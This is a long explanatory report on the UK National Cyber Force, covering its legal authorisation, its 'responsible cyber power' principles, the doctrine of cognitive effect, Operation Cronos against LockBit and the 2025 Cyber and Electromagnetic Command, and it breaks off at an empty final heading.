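# The UK National Cyber Force in British defence reviews and AI policy, 2021 to 2026

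## The National Cyber Force and the government papers that describe its role

The National Cyber Force (NCF) carries out the United Kingdom's offensive cyber operations. Its staff interfere with the computers, phones and networks of hostile states, terrorists and criminals to stop them from carrying out particular actions or to change how they behave. The government created the force in 2020 as a joint venture between the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Five official papers published between March 2021 and June 2025 are relevant to its role: a review of national security policy, an update to that review, a review of defence, a strategy for cyberspace and a strategy for military AI.

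The NCF's operations are secret, so nearly everything the public knows about the force comes from what the government has chosen to publish and some reporting by journalists. The government's papers are good evidence of what ministers want the force to do, but much weaker evidence of what it has done.

### What an offensive cyber operation is

The UK government's *National Cyber Strategy 2022* defines offensive cyber in its glossary as "adding, deleting or manipulating data on systems or networks" in order "to deliver a physical, virtual or cognitive effect". The NCF also calls such work a "cyber effects operation". A physical effect happens to a machine, such as a weapons system that no longer works properly. A virtual effect stays online, for example when an extremist video disappears from a platform or an account stops working. A cognitive effect changes what somebody thinks, as when a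 commander stops trusting the data on a screen. One operation can produce more than one of these effects.

On its own, that sentence would cover much ordinary office work, since anyone who saves a file adds data to a system. The glossary entry narrows the definition by adding that offensive operations often exploit technical vulnerabilities or use systems in ways their owners would not condone, and that they may rely on deception. The words "often" and "may" keep the definition loose, probably on purpose, because some of the force's work needs no break-in. According to the National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the fullest public account of how it operates, this work includes engaging directly with hostile people online to influence what they do.

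Cyber espionage can look like an offensive operation for most of its course, and may use the same technique to get in, but it aims at a different effect. A spy copies data and leaves the original unchanged, ideally without the owner noticing. All three verbs in the definition of offensive cyber describe a change to the data. The two activities also support each other. The National Cyber Force describes technical reconnaissance of a target before and during an operation, which is effectively spying. It may also covertly collect information about a hostile actor's activities and then reveal to that actor how much it knows.

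Cyber defence means protecting one's own systems, and in Britain this is mainly the job of bodies other than the National Cyber Force. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises the public and companies, manages the response to serious incidents and runs automated services that block attacks at scale. The UK government credits one NCSC programme with taking down 2.3 million malicious campaigns in a year. Defence Digital, a Ministry of Defence organisation, defends the military's own networks. The Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *Leading on cyber* describes Defence Digital's work as a constant competition to operate and defend networks and services.

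The NCF's work also overlaps with cyber defence. One of its three official categories of work is countering threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, which are the properties that cyber security is usually defined as protecting. If the force disabled a server that a gang was using to attack British companies, it would be using an offensive method for a defensive purpose. Under the current division of labour described on the National Cyber Force's *About us* page, the NCF counters serious threats in cyberspace, while the NCSC builds the country's resilience to them.

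### From programme to force

Britain conducted offensive cyber operations long before it created the National Cyber Force (NCF), which says the experience goes back more than two decades. BBC News' *UK's National Cyber Force comes out of the shadows* reports that Britain first used such operations in Afghanistan, and later against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria. In 2016 the government confirmed the campaign against Islamic State, and in 2018 the director of GCHQ described some of its results.

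That campaign is also the one the UK government describes at greatest length in its 2022 strategy. During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ used cyber tools alongside the coalition's military operations. They aimed to disrupt the group's communications, degrade its propaganda, spread distrust among its members and deny it equipment and networks. The government judges that this made "a significant contribution" to the coalition's efforts but does not quantify it. The campaign is a useful example of offensive cyber operations alongside a conventional battle, but it took place before the NCF existed.

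At that time the work ran under the National Offensive Cyber Programme, a collaboration between GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, revealed its successor, the National Cyber Force (NCF), in a speech on defence spending on 19 November 2020. The accompanying UK government announcement, *National Cyber Force Transforms country's cyber capabilities to protect UK*, presented the NCF as a partnership already conducting operations. The NCF put personnel from all the contributing bodies under one command for the first time.

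The National Cyber Force draws on four bodies. The Ministry of Defence brings experience of planning and running military operations, and GCHQ brings intelligence from around the world. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) knows how to recruit and run agents and secretly install technical equipment. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is part of the Ministry of Defence, provides scientific expertise.

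In the 2022 strategy, the UK government wrote that defence and intelligence provide roughly equal shares of the National Cyber Force's staff. A year later, the force itself wrote that it would reach this balance once its planned growth was complete. The later, more cautious wording is probably more accurate.

### Command, money and headquarters

According to the National Cyber Force (NCF), its commander reports jointly to the director of GCHQ, Anne Keast-Butler, and to General Sir Rob Magowan, who heads Cyber and Specialist Operations Command. This joint military command, formerly Strategic Command, also contains the new body that coordinates the armed forces' requests for offensive cyber operations.

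The first two commanders came from different sides of the partnership. James Babbage, a GCHQ officer for nearly 30 years, led the force from its start, although the government did not name him publicly until April 2023, more than two years later. The UK government's *New Commander of the National Cyber Force appointed* announced the selection of Air Vice-Marshal Tim Neal-Hopes, who moved from a senior cyber and intelligence post in Strategic Command and took over in October 2023. *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*, by the journalist Alexander Martin (2026), reported that a third commander took up the post in September 2026. Officials had still not named that person by mid-November, an unremarkable delay given how long Babbage served before he was named.

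On 16 November 2026 King Charles III opened the force's permanent headquarters, Ribble House, near the Lancashire village of Samlesbury, where staff had already moved in. The force also works from other sites around the country. Martin (2026), in *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force, UK’s offensive hacking unit*, puts the government's commitment to the NCF at £5 billion through 2030. The 2022 strategy is less specific about NCF funding. In it, the UK government promises £2.6 billion over three years for cyber and outdated government IT, plus "significant investment" in the NCF.

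### Who authorises an operation

Parliament did not pass an act to create the NCF. The force operates under laws that already governed the intelligence agencies, mainly the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The National Cyber Force also cites the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000.

The 1994 Act allows GCHQ to interfere with equipment as well as monitor it, but only for three purposes: national security, the country's economic well-being, and the prevention or detection of serious crime. The NCF has the same three purposes, and its operations must fall within GCHQ's functions and meet its obligations under the Act, even when a military commander requests them. They also need warrants or authorisations under whichever of the three Acts applies. In an armed conflict, the law of war applies as well.

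The Foreign Secretary and the Defence Secretary, who in November 2026 were Ed Miliband and Wes Streeting, answer for the force. BBC News reported that GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence had fought for a long time over which of them would be in charge, and settled on giving each minister a part in approving different types of operation. In its published accounts, the government says the two ministers are jointly responsible but does not explain how they divide the cases.

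Outside the chain of command, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews the use of the legal powers, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the force. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the covert use of state powers, also has jurisdiction over the force. The government describes this system as one of the strongest in the world, as part of its wider argument that Britain is a "responsible cyber power".

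### What the force has disclosed

The earliest official examples of NCF operations were hypothetical. The November 2020 announcement listed three things that cyber operations "could include": interfering with a terrorist's mobile phone so that he cannot reach his contacts, helping to keep serious crimes such as child abuse and fraud off the internet, and protecting British military aircraft from hostile weapons systems. The UK government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), usually known as the Integrated Review, repeated these examples almost unchanged four months later. The 2022 strategy has a longer list of what the NCF "could" do, with additions such as disrupting attempts to evade international sanctions and protecting civilians' access to information in a humanitarian crisis.

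The wording changed in April 2023. The UK government's *National Cyber Force reveals how daily cyber operations protect the UK* listed six kinds of operation that the force had actually delivered over the previous three years:

- protecting military deployments overseas
- disrupting terrorist groups
- countering sophisticated and continuous cyber threats
- countering disinformation campaigns by states
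- reducing the threat of foreign interference in democratic elections
- removing child sexual abuse material from public parts of the internet

The National Cyber Force gives a little more detail in the longer paper it published on the same day. For example, it used findings from behavioural science to undermine the working methods of certain advanced hacking groups, and reports that the effect lasted longer than in earlier operations. It has also sent cyber capabilities with deployed troops to give the commander on the spot more ways to protect them. But the paper identifies no hacking group, deployment or date, and gives no figures to support the claim of a longer-lasting effect.

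States are the most sensitive targets. When the force first became public, officials would not tell BBC News whether Britain had used offensive cyber against other countries, though there had been reports of operations against Russia after the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. By 2023 the NCF was willing to say that it had countered threats from states, in some cases by disrupting their networks, but it still did not name the states. The NCF's website now gives the same six kinds of operation that the force listed in 2023.

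The force has two reasons for this silence. A target that does not know an operation caused its problems may lose confidence in its own equipment or people, which adds to the operation's effect. An adversary that learns how an operation worked can also build better defences. Both reasons are sensible, but the silence means that nobody outside government can check how often a disclosed kind of operation was used or whether it worked.

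### The five papers and their standing

In order of publication, the papers are these:

- March 2021: in the Integrated Review, the UK government under Boris Johnson set goals for security, defence, development and foreign policy to 2025, as "a guide for action" for officials and a basis for later spending decisions.
- December 2021: the National Cyber Strategy 2022, which the Cabinet Office leads, turned the review's priorities for cyberspace into a programme of aims and actions to 2025.
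- June 2022: the Ministry of Defence issued the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a departmental plan for adopting AI across the armed forces and the ministry.
- March 2023: Rishi Sunak, by then Prime Minister, presented the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023) to Parliament to update the 2021 review after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and amid sharper competition between states.
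- June 2025: the Strategic Defence Review, which the Labour government of Keir Starmer had commissioned from outside reviewers, made 62 recommendations for reforming defence, and the government accepted all of them.

A review sets direction across a wide area of policy, and a strategy sets aims for one field within it. Neither is law, and a later government can drop either. The government lays such papers before Parliament or deposits copies in its libraries, as the Cabinet Office's *National Cyber Strategy 2022* statement records for the cyber strategy, but Parliament does not vote them into force. None of the five papers can authorise an NCF operation, which requires ministers to act under the statutes.

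The 2022 strategy also serves as the "national strategy" required by the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Those regulations cover the security of essential services such as power, water and hospitals, and give the strategy no legal force over offensive operations.

In the first four papers, the government or one of its departments describes its own policy. The 2025 review is the work of three people from outside the government: George Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser on Russia. Its recommendations became government policy only because ministers accepted them, and the ministry still had to find the money and people to carry them out.

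## The force as an instrument of "responsible cyber power", 2021 to 2023

The British government called the country a "responsible cyber power" in the Integrated Review of March 2021, the National Cyber Strategy 2022 and the Integrated Review Refresh of March 2023. The National Cyber Force (NCF) did not explain what the phrase meant for its own operations until April 2023.

### From national power to routine use

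The UK government's Integrated Review treated strength in cyberspace as part of national power. The government wanted science and technology to be among its top national security priorities, with "a particular emphasis on growing our cyber power". In his foreword, Boris Johnson named the NCF and a new counter-terrorism centre as capabilities the government would "bring to bear".

Jeremy Fleming, then director of GCHQ, had used "cyber power" to mean a nation that can direct or influence how others behave in cyberspace. The review defined it more broadly, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK's Integrated Review and the future of cyber* points out. Under the heading "A responsible cyber power", the government listed Britain's third place in a Harvard ranking of cyber powers, Belfast's cyber security industry and fellowships for women. The list did not cover how Britain should behave when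 it interferes with other people's computers.

For the NCF, the review's important commitment was to make "much more integrated, creative and routine use" of the state's full range of levers, including the force's offensive tools. The Stack, a technology news site, highlighted the passage in its coverage. "Routine" meant that Britain would use cyber operations more often, as an everyday instrument rather than one reserved for emergencies. The NCF also traces a second commitment to the review, to shape new rules so that states, including Britain, develop and use offensive cyber tools responsibly.

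The 2021 Defence Command Paper committed the armed forces to "persistent engagement", which the UK government later summarised as more proactive, forward-deployed forces that compete with adversaries, below the threshold of armed conflict where necessary.

### The 2022 strategy and the 2023 Refresh

The National Cyber Strategy 2022 set out a vision of Britain remaining a "responsible and democratic cyber power" that could use cyberspace to defend and advance its interests. The NCF's work falls under the fifth of the strategy's five pillars, which covers detecting, disrupting and deterring adversaries. Under this pillar, the force aims to disrupt hostile states, criminals and terrorists, and to act through cyberspace to support national security and counter serious crime.

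The National Cyber Force (NCF) argues that Britain's own resilience comes first, but that security also requires "actively tackling the cyber dependencies of adversaries". The strategy therefore needs both the National Cyber Security Centre and the NCF.

The Refresh of March 2023 mostly repeats earlier policy. The UK government judged that the broad direction of 2021 "remains right" and listed tasks for the NCF that were familiar from the earlier papers, such as countering sanctions evasion. It also wrote that the spread of threats "has vindicated the UK's substantial investment in the National Cyber Force". More threats may well justify having such a force, but they are not evidence that it works. The government also announced £5 billion in extra defence money in the Refresh, but all of it went to the nuclear programme and munitions rather than the NCF.

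In the Refresh, the government said that it declares its offensive cyber capabilities to NATO through the NCF, and mentioned the nuclear deterrent in the same sentence. It also promised to publish more detail on how the NCF conducts operations, and did so within weeks.

### Accountable, precise and calibrated

*Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* sets out the National Cyber Force's three principles for responsible operations. Accountable operations are legal and ethical, in line with domestic and international law and national values. Precise operations are timed and aimed using a deep understanding of the target's environment. Calibrated operations require staff to assess the likely impact in context, including the risk of escalation, and to keep adjusting the operation as circumstances change.

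The force uses these principles to distinguish its influence work from the large-scale disinformation that some adversaries spread. British operators may also deceive people online, so the claimed difference lies in scale, targeting and legal control.

These standards are loose. For example, the definitions set no limit on accidental damage and leave much to the judgment of the people who approve each operation. The NCF acknowledges that responsible use is hard to define in practice, and that indirect or slow-building effects are hard to measure.

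### How the doctrine of cognitive effect works

The same paper introduced the "doctrine of cognitive effect", the NCF's name for using cyber operations to change how adversaries perceive their situation, decide and behave. Hostile organisations depend on digital systems to gather information, communicate and coordinate their people. The force interferes with those systems so that, for example, messages fail to arrive at a critical moment or data becomes unreliable. People who notice the faults begin to doubt their equipment. They may double-check everything, delay decisions or abandon a tool that still works. This disrupts their plans, and some may give up what they were doing.

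In the NCF's experience, making a system work badly over a period often has a greater cognitive effect than shutting it down, partly because a target can sometimes replace a dead system quickly. The target's loss of confidence may also outlast the technical fault. The force keeps destructive operations as an option, and sometimes it only wants to prevent one event, such as the release of an extremist video. It rarely expects a single operation to be decisive, so it links several into a campaign, alongside other measures such as sanctions or police action.

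*New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest outside discussion of the doctrine. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published the collection of essays in July 2026. The NCF funded it, the force's commander at the time wrote the foreword, and a serving official contributed a chapter. The views are the contributors' own, and several contributors criticise the force's principles.

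Two of the contributors, Monica Kello and Richard Harknett, argue that the doctrine works through friction, by which they mean deliberately impeding the normal functioning of an adversary's environment. At the technical level, friction makes systems unreliable. At the organisational level it upsets working procedures, and at the psychological level it turns the resulting confusion into distrust, fear or shame. The target notices some of this disruption at once, but Kello and Harknett are more interested in subtler complications, such as a software update that seems to have gone wrong, because staff can spend weeks investigating them and blaming each other.

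In another chapter, the researcher Neil Ashdown quotes the historian Rory Cormac, who says the NCF's approach "feels familiar" from Britain's long practice of covert operations. Ashdown goes back further, to the First World War, when British control of telegraph networks helped to push enemies onto less secure channels and made them doubt their communications. He thinks Britain is distinctive today in how readily it mixes technical and psychological effects, whereas American doctrine separates cyber operations from information operations much more sharply.

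### Operation Cronos as an illustration

Too little is public about any NCF operation to test the doctrine, so Kello and Harknett use Operation Cronos as their test case. This campaign against the LockBit ransomware group became public in February 2024. The National Crime Agency (NCA), a law enforcement body, led it with foreign partners. The NCA designed the operation independently and did not formally follow the NCF's doctrine.

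LockBit rented its ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, to criminal "affiliates" for a share of the proceeds. It had more than 2,500 victims and had extorted over $500 million. The group needed affiliates to trust its platform and its promise of anonymity. It also needed victims to believe that paying would get their files back and their stolen data deleted.

Investigators first entered LockBit's systems and stayed there unnoticed. They then took over the platform affiliates used to run attacks and the website where the group threatened to publish stolen data. The partners took down 34 servers, obtained more than 1,500 decryption tools and froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts. These actions caused technical friction, and organisational friction followed because LockBit could no longer communicate securely with its affiliates or guide them to new infrastructure. It put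 up a new leak site within a week, but filled it with victims from earlier attacks.

The psychological part was the most unusual. The NCA used LockBit's own site to post daily disclosures about the group and a countdown to the naming of its leader. It revealed the usernames of 194 affiliates and showed that the group had kept victims' data after they had paid to have it deleted. In May 2024 the authorities named the leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, and Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. Other criminals, many of whom already disliked him, mocked him and kept their distance.

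Kello and Harknett conclude that LockBit never recovered effectively, and link the operation to a wider loss of trust among ransomware criminals and a fall in ransom payments. The damage to LockBit is well documented, but the wider effects are harder to attribute to one operation, and much of the evidence comes from interviews with NCA officials, who have an interest in the operation's success.

One of those officials was James Babbage, the NCF's first commander. The two scholars believe that the NCA and the NCF recognised the importance of cognitive effects independently. That may be right, but Martin reported that Babbage had moved from the NCF to the NCA in 2023, so he could have carried ideas between them.

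Cronos also differs from a typical NCF operation because the NCA wanted everyone to know it was responsible, and the publicity produced much of the psychological effect. The NCF does not usually acknowledge its operations, and sometimes wants the target to think that only a fault has occurred. Cronos is therefore good evidence that loss of trust can cripple an organisation, but it provides little evidence of whether hidden interference can do the same.

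### The case for restraint

Some of the arguments for restraint are political. Acting lawfully makes it easier for allies to join in and for the public to trust a secret organisation. It also supports British diplomacy. In the Refresh, the UK government set out to win international agreement on limits to destructive and destabilising cyber activity, and it would struggle if its own force ignored them.

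There are operational reasons too. The National Cyber Force warns that hitting the same adversary repeatedly may only encourage it to protect itself better. The force usually prefers tailored action against a range of priority targets, which also suits a country with limited means. Cyber persistence theory, an influential American school of thought that Harknett helped to found, holds that states gain security in cyberspace through continuous campaigns. Ashdown points out that this would be daunting even for a major power, let alone Britain.

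Restraint in this sense is compatible with regular use of the tools. When Babbage launched the 2023 paper, he said that "red buttons become rusty buttons". The NCF says it operates daily, and regards constant practice as its main preparation for a crisis.

### Does it handicap Britain?

Critics of Western caution argue that legal oversight slows decisions and pushes planners towards narrow technical targets, while adversaries hide behind proxies and deny involvement. Charl van der Walt and three co-authors set out this criticism in the RUSI collection and compare Britain with Russia and China.

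Russian doctrine treats cyber operations as one part of a permanent "information confrontation" that also includes propaganda, psychological operations and electronic warfare. Russian agencies use criminals, companies and local recruits, which makes the state's involvement harder to prove. Chinese doctrine likewise places hacking within a wider effort to shape opinion and narrow an opponent's choices, in both peace and war. Both governments aim at whole societies, whereas the few publicised British cyber operations have had carefully selected targets, such as Islamic State's communications.

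Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos raise a different objection, that Britain's commitment to responsibility may limit its ability to conduct cyber campaigns effectively in wartime. They treat military cyber operations as a form of manoeuvre, in which a state builds up access, disruption and positional advantage over time. They describe six types of campaign, from attacks on military assets to the degradation of civilian infrastructure, and trace them through eight phases of cyber warfare. Such campaigns can weaken an enemy's ability to fight, recover and govern.

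Part of that limit would remain even if the government stopped using the phrase "responsible cyber power", because the law of war restricts attacks on civilian objects. The principles matter when the law would permit an operation but ministers still hold back, perhaps because they fear escalation. In a war for national survival, ministers might well judge that risk differently, and the principle of calibration seems flexible enough to allow that.

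A harder problem is whether the doctrine of cognitive effect suits such a war. Slowly eroding an enemy's confidence is of little use to a pilot who needs an air defence radar to fail that night. Ashdown notes that the NCF grew out of counterterrorism, against enemies far weaker than Britain. Andrew Dwyer, an academic who contributed to the collection's conclusion, wants the force to examine the limits of cognitive effects in conflicts where disabling military equipment matters more.

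### Restraint as a source of strength

Van der Walt and his co-authors argue that Russia and China also work under constraints, though of a different kind, and that responsibility is therefore not itself the handicap. Russian and Chinese operators answer to political leaders. They tailor messages precisely to spread distrust, and Russia calibrates its pressure to stay below the level that would trigger NATO's mutual defence clause.

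On this account, Britain's weakness is that it applies its principles within too technical an idea of cyberspace. The 2022 strategy defines cyberspace as an "interdependent network of information technology", which leaves out the people who use it. If Britain also saw the contest as one over perception and legitimacy, the principles could become a "force multiplier". They would clarify the purpose of an operation and settle in advance what staff may do, so staff would spend less time arguing. They would also draw on democratic strengths such as transparency.

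The first half of this reply is persuasive, since clear rules can speed up decisions and states that rely on deniable proxies have control problems of their own. But the reply somewhat overstates its criticism of British thinking, because the NCF's doctrine is explicitly about what adversaries believe. Transparency is also a difficult strength for the NCF to use, because the force depends on ambiguity. It can expose a hostile state's activities, as it says it does, but it cannot say much about its own operations without losing some of their effect.

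Officials have recently become a little more open. In November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan, one of the two officials to whom the NCF's commander reports, told Sky News that the force was "absolutely" conducting offensive operations. He named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as threats and said "there's going to be a cost" to their cyber activity. *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (Matthews, 2026) presented this as confirmation that Britain was attacking all four countries. The quoted remarks strongly suggest this but do not confirm it.

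Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, told Matthews that governments might be speaking openly to intimidate these states, and that it had long been clear this does not work. The NCF came close to this view in 2023, when it found limited evidence that cyber operations can be a primary contributor to deterrence and described their role as a supporting one.

### The missing National Cyber Action Plan

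The National Cyber Action Plan is the successor to the 2022 strategy. The RUSI contributors were still awaiting it when they wrote, and the government has not published it as of 5 December 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that the plan was first due by the end of 2025 and was close to publication in July 2026, when Keir Starmer's resignation delayed it. Officials then missed a date in mid-November and now aim for 9 December. The separate Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 covers the security of the government's own systems, according to The Record's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset*.

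There is therefore no official text on what the NCF will have to do under the new plan. Martin understands that the plan will have three pillars, called Threat, Growth and Resilience. People familiar with it also expect it to draw on a lecture by Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, who divided cyberspace into near, mid and far spaces. Near space covers the defence of individual organisations, mid space covers shared infrastructure such as cloud services, and far space covers offensive action against adversaries, which is the NCF's work.

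## The 2025 review and the new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, written by three outside reviewers, proposed changing how the armed forces request help from the National Cyber Force (NCF), but not the NCF's powers or methods. Military requests for offensive cyber operations would go through a new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command (CyberEM Command), which would also direct the defence of military networks.

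### Why cyber and radio signals became one domain

Military planners divide their activity into domains such as land, sea, air and space. The reviewers treated cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of waves that carries radio and radar signals, as a single additional domain called CyberEM. It includes offensive and defensive cyber operations as well as electromagnetic warfare. Examples of electromagnetic warfare are jamming the signals that steer a drone, intercepting an enemy's communications and protecting British forces from jamming and interception.

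A cyber operator changes data or software inside a network, while a jammer directs energy at a receiver to drown out the signal it needs. Carolyn Swinney, a serving RAF officer who wrote a chapter on the new command for the collection by MacColl and colleagues, considers the combined domain an organisational convenience that should not obscure this difference. But cyber and electromagnetic operations do overlap on the battlefield, for example when someone near a drone hacks its software by radio. Swinney also points to Ukraine, where Russia has timed jamming, false signals and cyber disruption to coincide with artillery fire and troop movements.

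The reviewers' main complaint was about organisation. Britain had spent heavily on this work for decades and had "pockets of excellence", but these risked "being less than the sum of their parts". Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025) lists several of these, including the army's Cyber and Electromagnetic Effects Group, the navy's Information Warfare Group, the Air and Space Warfare Centre and Space Command. The reviewers wanted a single point of authority over such units, modelled on Space Command, that would coordinate operations without carrying all of them out ("to cohere but not execute").

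### Who directs, who asks and who acts

CyberEM Command has the most control over defensive cyber operations, which it directs by setting priorities, giving tasks to supporting agencies and allocating resources. The ministry's chief information officer and Defence Digital still set the standards for cyber resilience, and the command makes the rest of the military follow them.

The command decides which offensive operations the military wants from the NCF and in what order, on behalf of the Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces. The NCF carries out the operations. The reviewers added that the arrangement "should not affect the NCF's authorities or how it conducts operations", so the command cannot give the NCF legal powers it lacks or dictate its methods.

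A third role belongs to the joint commander, the officer in charge of a military operation involving more than one service. This officer is responsible for integrating any cyber effects into the operation, with support from CyberEM Command.

The army, navy and air force keep their own electromagnetic warfare units and develop them to standards the command sets. The reviewers wanted decisions about delivery to stay at the "most appropriate lowest level" because they worried that central direction would slow the services and special forces in a fast-moving fight.

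The new command does not run cyber attacks or have authority over GCHQ. Execution stays with the NCF, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* correctly states. Some press coverage blurred these roles and could easily give a different impression. SC Media UK's *UK Launches CyberEM Command For War Integration* described a body that would unify offensive and defensive activity across the military and the intelligence agencies, though it added that the command would not execute operations. The Independent's *New command will counter ‘continual and intensifying’ cyber warfare, says Healey* reported that the command would "co-ordinate offensive moves" with the NCF.

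Some specialists also overstate the change. Swinney writes that CyberEM Command now sets the NCF's operational priorities, but this is true only of the NCF's work for the military. The reviewers are partly to blame, because they gave the command authority over "enterprise-wide operational priorities for activities in the domain", which could be taken to include everything the NCF does. Elsewhere they limited the command to setting the military's demand. The narrower reading must be correct, because the NCF also works against organised crime and for the intelligence agencies.

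### An illustration: switching off an air-defence network

In a hypothetical case, a British joint commander planning an air strike wants the enemy's air-defence radars out of action for half an hour on a particular night.

The commander's staff start with the tools the armed forces already own. Aircraft could fire missiles at the radars. The RAF's StormShroud drone can create false radar returns, and the army is buying a drone that listens for enemy radars. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher, suggests in RUSI's *The Time-Crunch for CyberEM Command’s Challenges* that the two drones could complement each other. None of this needs the NCF, but suppose the staff also want a cyber operation that stops aircraft from appearing on the radar operators' screens.

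That request goes to CyberEM Command, whose staff rank it against requests from the rest of the military and then take it to the NCF.

The NCF then works out whether it can do the job. It may already have a way into the network, or it may need months to find one. It also has to judge whether the effect could spread, for instance to civilian air traffic control. The operation needs the same legal authorisation and ministerial approval as any other, and the law of war applies. If the operation is feasible and approved, NCF staff carry it out.

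The joint commander has to get the timing right. If the radars fail an hour early, the enemy may restart them before the aircraft arrive. British jamming could also cut a radio link that the cyber operation depends on. The reviewers proposed a Spectrum Coordination Office, possibly inside CyberEM Command, to coordinate the military's use of the spectrum. It could help prevent such accidents.

As a precedent, Swinney cites reports that cyber and electronic attacks compromised Syrian air-defence radars and showed their operators a false picture when Israeli aircraft bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007. She warns that such examples are rare and that some details are disputed. She also cites research by Aaron and Nataliya Brantly, who found that cyberattacks in the war in Ukraine were less suited to reliable short-term battlefield effects than many people had expected. It would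 therefore be sensible for commanders to keep missiles and jammers ready as a backup.

If GCHQ has been using the same access to the network to read the enemy's military traffic, blinding the radars would probably expose that access. CyberEM Command can tell the NCF that the strike is the military's most urgent request, but it has no power to rank that request against the needs of an intelligence agency.

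The 2025 Strategic Defence Review calls for "a robust governance mechanism" through which the military would prioritise and task NCF activity. It does not name anyone to settle disputes between the military and GCHQ, reserve a share of the NCF's capacity for the military, set a deadline for the NCF to answer requests or provide a different rule for wartime. A dispute would presumably go first to the NCF commander's two superiors, one at GCHQ and one in the military, and then to the Foreign and Defence Secretaries. There may well be a classified procedure for settling such cases quickly. If there is not, a strike planned for a particular night could be over before the two sides agree.

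### From announcement to working force

John Healey, then Defence Secretary, announced the command on 29 May 2025, a few days before the review came out. The ministry's press release, *UK Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to be Established* (2025), also announced the digital targeting web, a £1 billion network to link sensors and weapons. General Sir Jim Hockenhull, the head of Strategic Command, was to lead the new body from Corsham in Wiltshire, according to Computing's *UK commits over £1bn to cyber and digital defence*.

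Healey justified the command by saying that military networks had faced more than 90,000 "sub-threshold" attacks, meaning attacks below the level of armed conflict, in two years. In his *Strategic Defence Review oral statement* to Parliament, he presented the command as a way "to defend Britain in the grey zone", another term for such hostility. The emphasis on defence matches the powers the reviewers gave the command.

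The reviewers wanted the command to reach initial operating capability, meaning a basic working version, by the end of 2025. On 1 July, ministers announced in the written statement *Defence Reform* (UK Parliament, 2025) that the command's parent organisation, Strategic Command, would become Cyber and Specialist Operations Command. The change took effect on 1 September. The parent organisation has 26,000 people at 130 sites. Despite its new name, most of its branches do work other than cyber, including special forces, military medicine and officer education.

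CyberEM Command also changed its name, to the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force. In a post of 10 December 2025, Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (2025) listed the force's launch among the achievements of its first 100 days, but gave no launch date and did not mention initial operating capability. In mid-November 2026, *Is Britain's Military Winning The War In Cyberspace?* (Vickers, 2026) reported that the military's cyber command had recently marked its first anniversary. That would put the launch in autumn 2025, unless Vickers meant the parent command. Either way, the organisation existed before the deadline, though it is less clear how much it could do by then.

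The new name, Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, could be confused with that of Britain's National Cyber Force. Only the National Cyber Force carries out offensive cyber operations.

### The hunt forces

After about a year, the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force had more than 700 military personnel and civil servants. Its commander, Major General Mike Fayers, described part of their work to The Times in November 2026. *UK military 'hunt forces' look to track down cyber criminals* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Fayers sends teams to countries in Europe and Asia, with each host's agreement, to look for hackers preparing to attack British military systems. The hackers may work for a state or for themselves. Fayers said the force now defends "forward of our own networks", whereas "historically we have defended on our territory".

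Fayers spoke of sending people "physically to places to virtually hunt for the adversary". They would travel in person but hunt on computers, so headlines about tracking down criminals "in real world" give the wrong impression.

In *Hunting hackers*, two academics explained to Forces News why the teams would need to travel. Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI said that many military systems have no connection to the internet, and that working on site builds trust and avoids transferring sensitive data. Tim Stevens of King's College London speculated that the teams might also combine cyber work with jamming, which only works at short range, but Fayers described a defensive mission.

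According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of the interview, *Британия направила военных специалистов для борьбы с хакерами за границей* (2026), the operations often need specific permission from the Defence Secretary, and one was under way while Fayers was speaking. The Defence Secretary shares responsibility for NCF operations with the Foreign Secretary. The difference makes sense if hunting counts as defending military systems, which the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force directs itself.

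The division between the two organisations could still become hard to maintain. A hunt team that finds an intruder in a host's network and helps to remove it is doing defensive work, but disabling the server the intruder came from, perhaps in a third country, would be an offensive operation and a job for the NCF. The faster the response has to be, the more awkward this handover becomes. Fayers said that AI has cut the time available to fix some vulnerabilities from days to minutes.

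### The case for the command

Chatham House made the most enthusiastic case for the command, within days of the review's publication. It argued that hacking, jamming and influence operations increasingly happen together, so separate chains of command no longer suit them. A single body should give commanders a better picture of what is happening, avoid duplicated work and speed up responses. It would also give NATO allies one British organisation to deal with, and perhaps a model to copy. Chatham House also thought the clear split between setting priorities and carrying out operations would help.

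Much of this is plausible, particularly for defensive work, which the command has the power to direct. But the comment describes a body that would bring cyber, electromagnetic and information operations into a "single structure", and the reviewers proposed something looser. The services keep their electromagnetic units, the NCF stays outside the command, and the reviewers hoped only that the command would make it easier to coordinate information operations with the rest. Chatham House also warned that without sustained funding, skilled recruits and cooperation between organisations with different habits, the command could become "another well-intentioned reform".

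### Doubts about detail, people and culture

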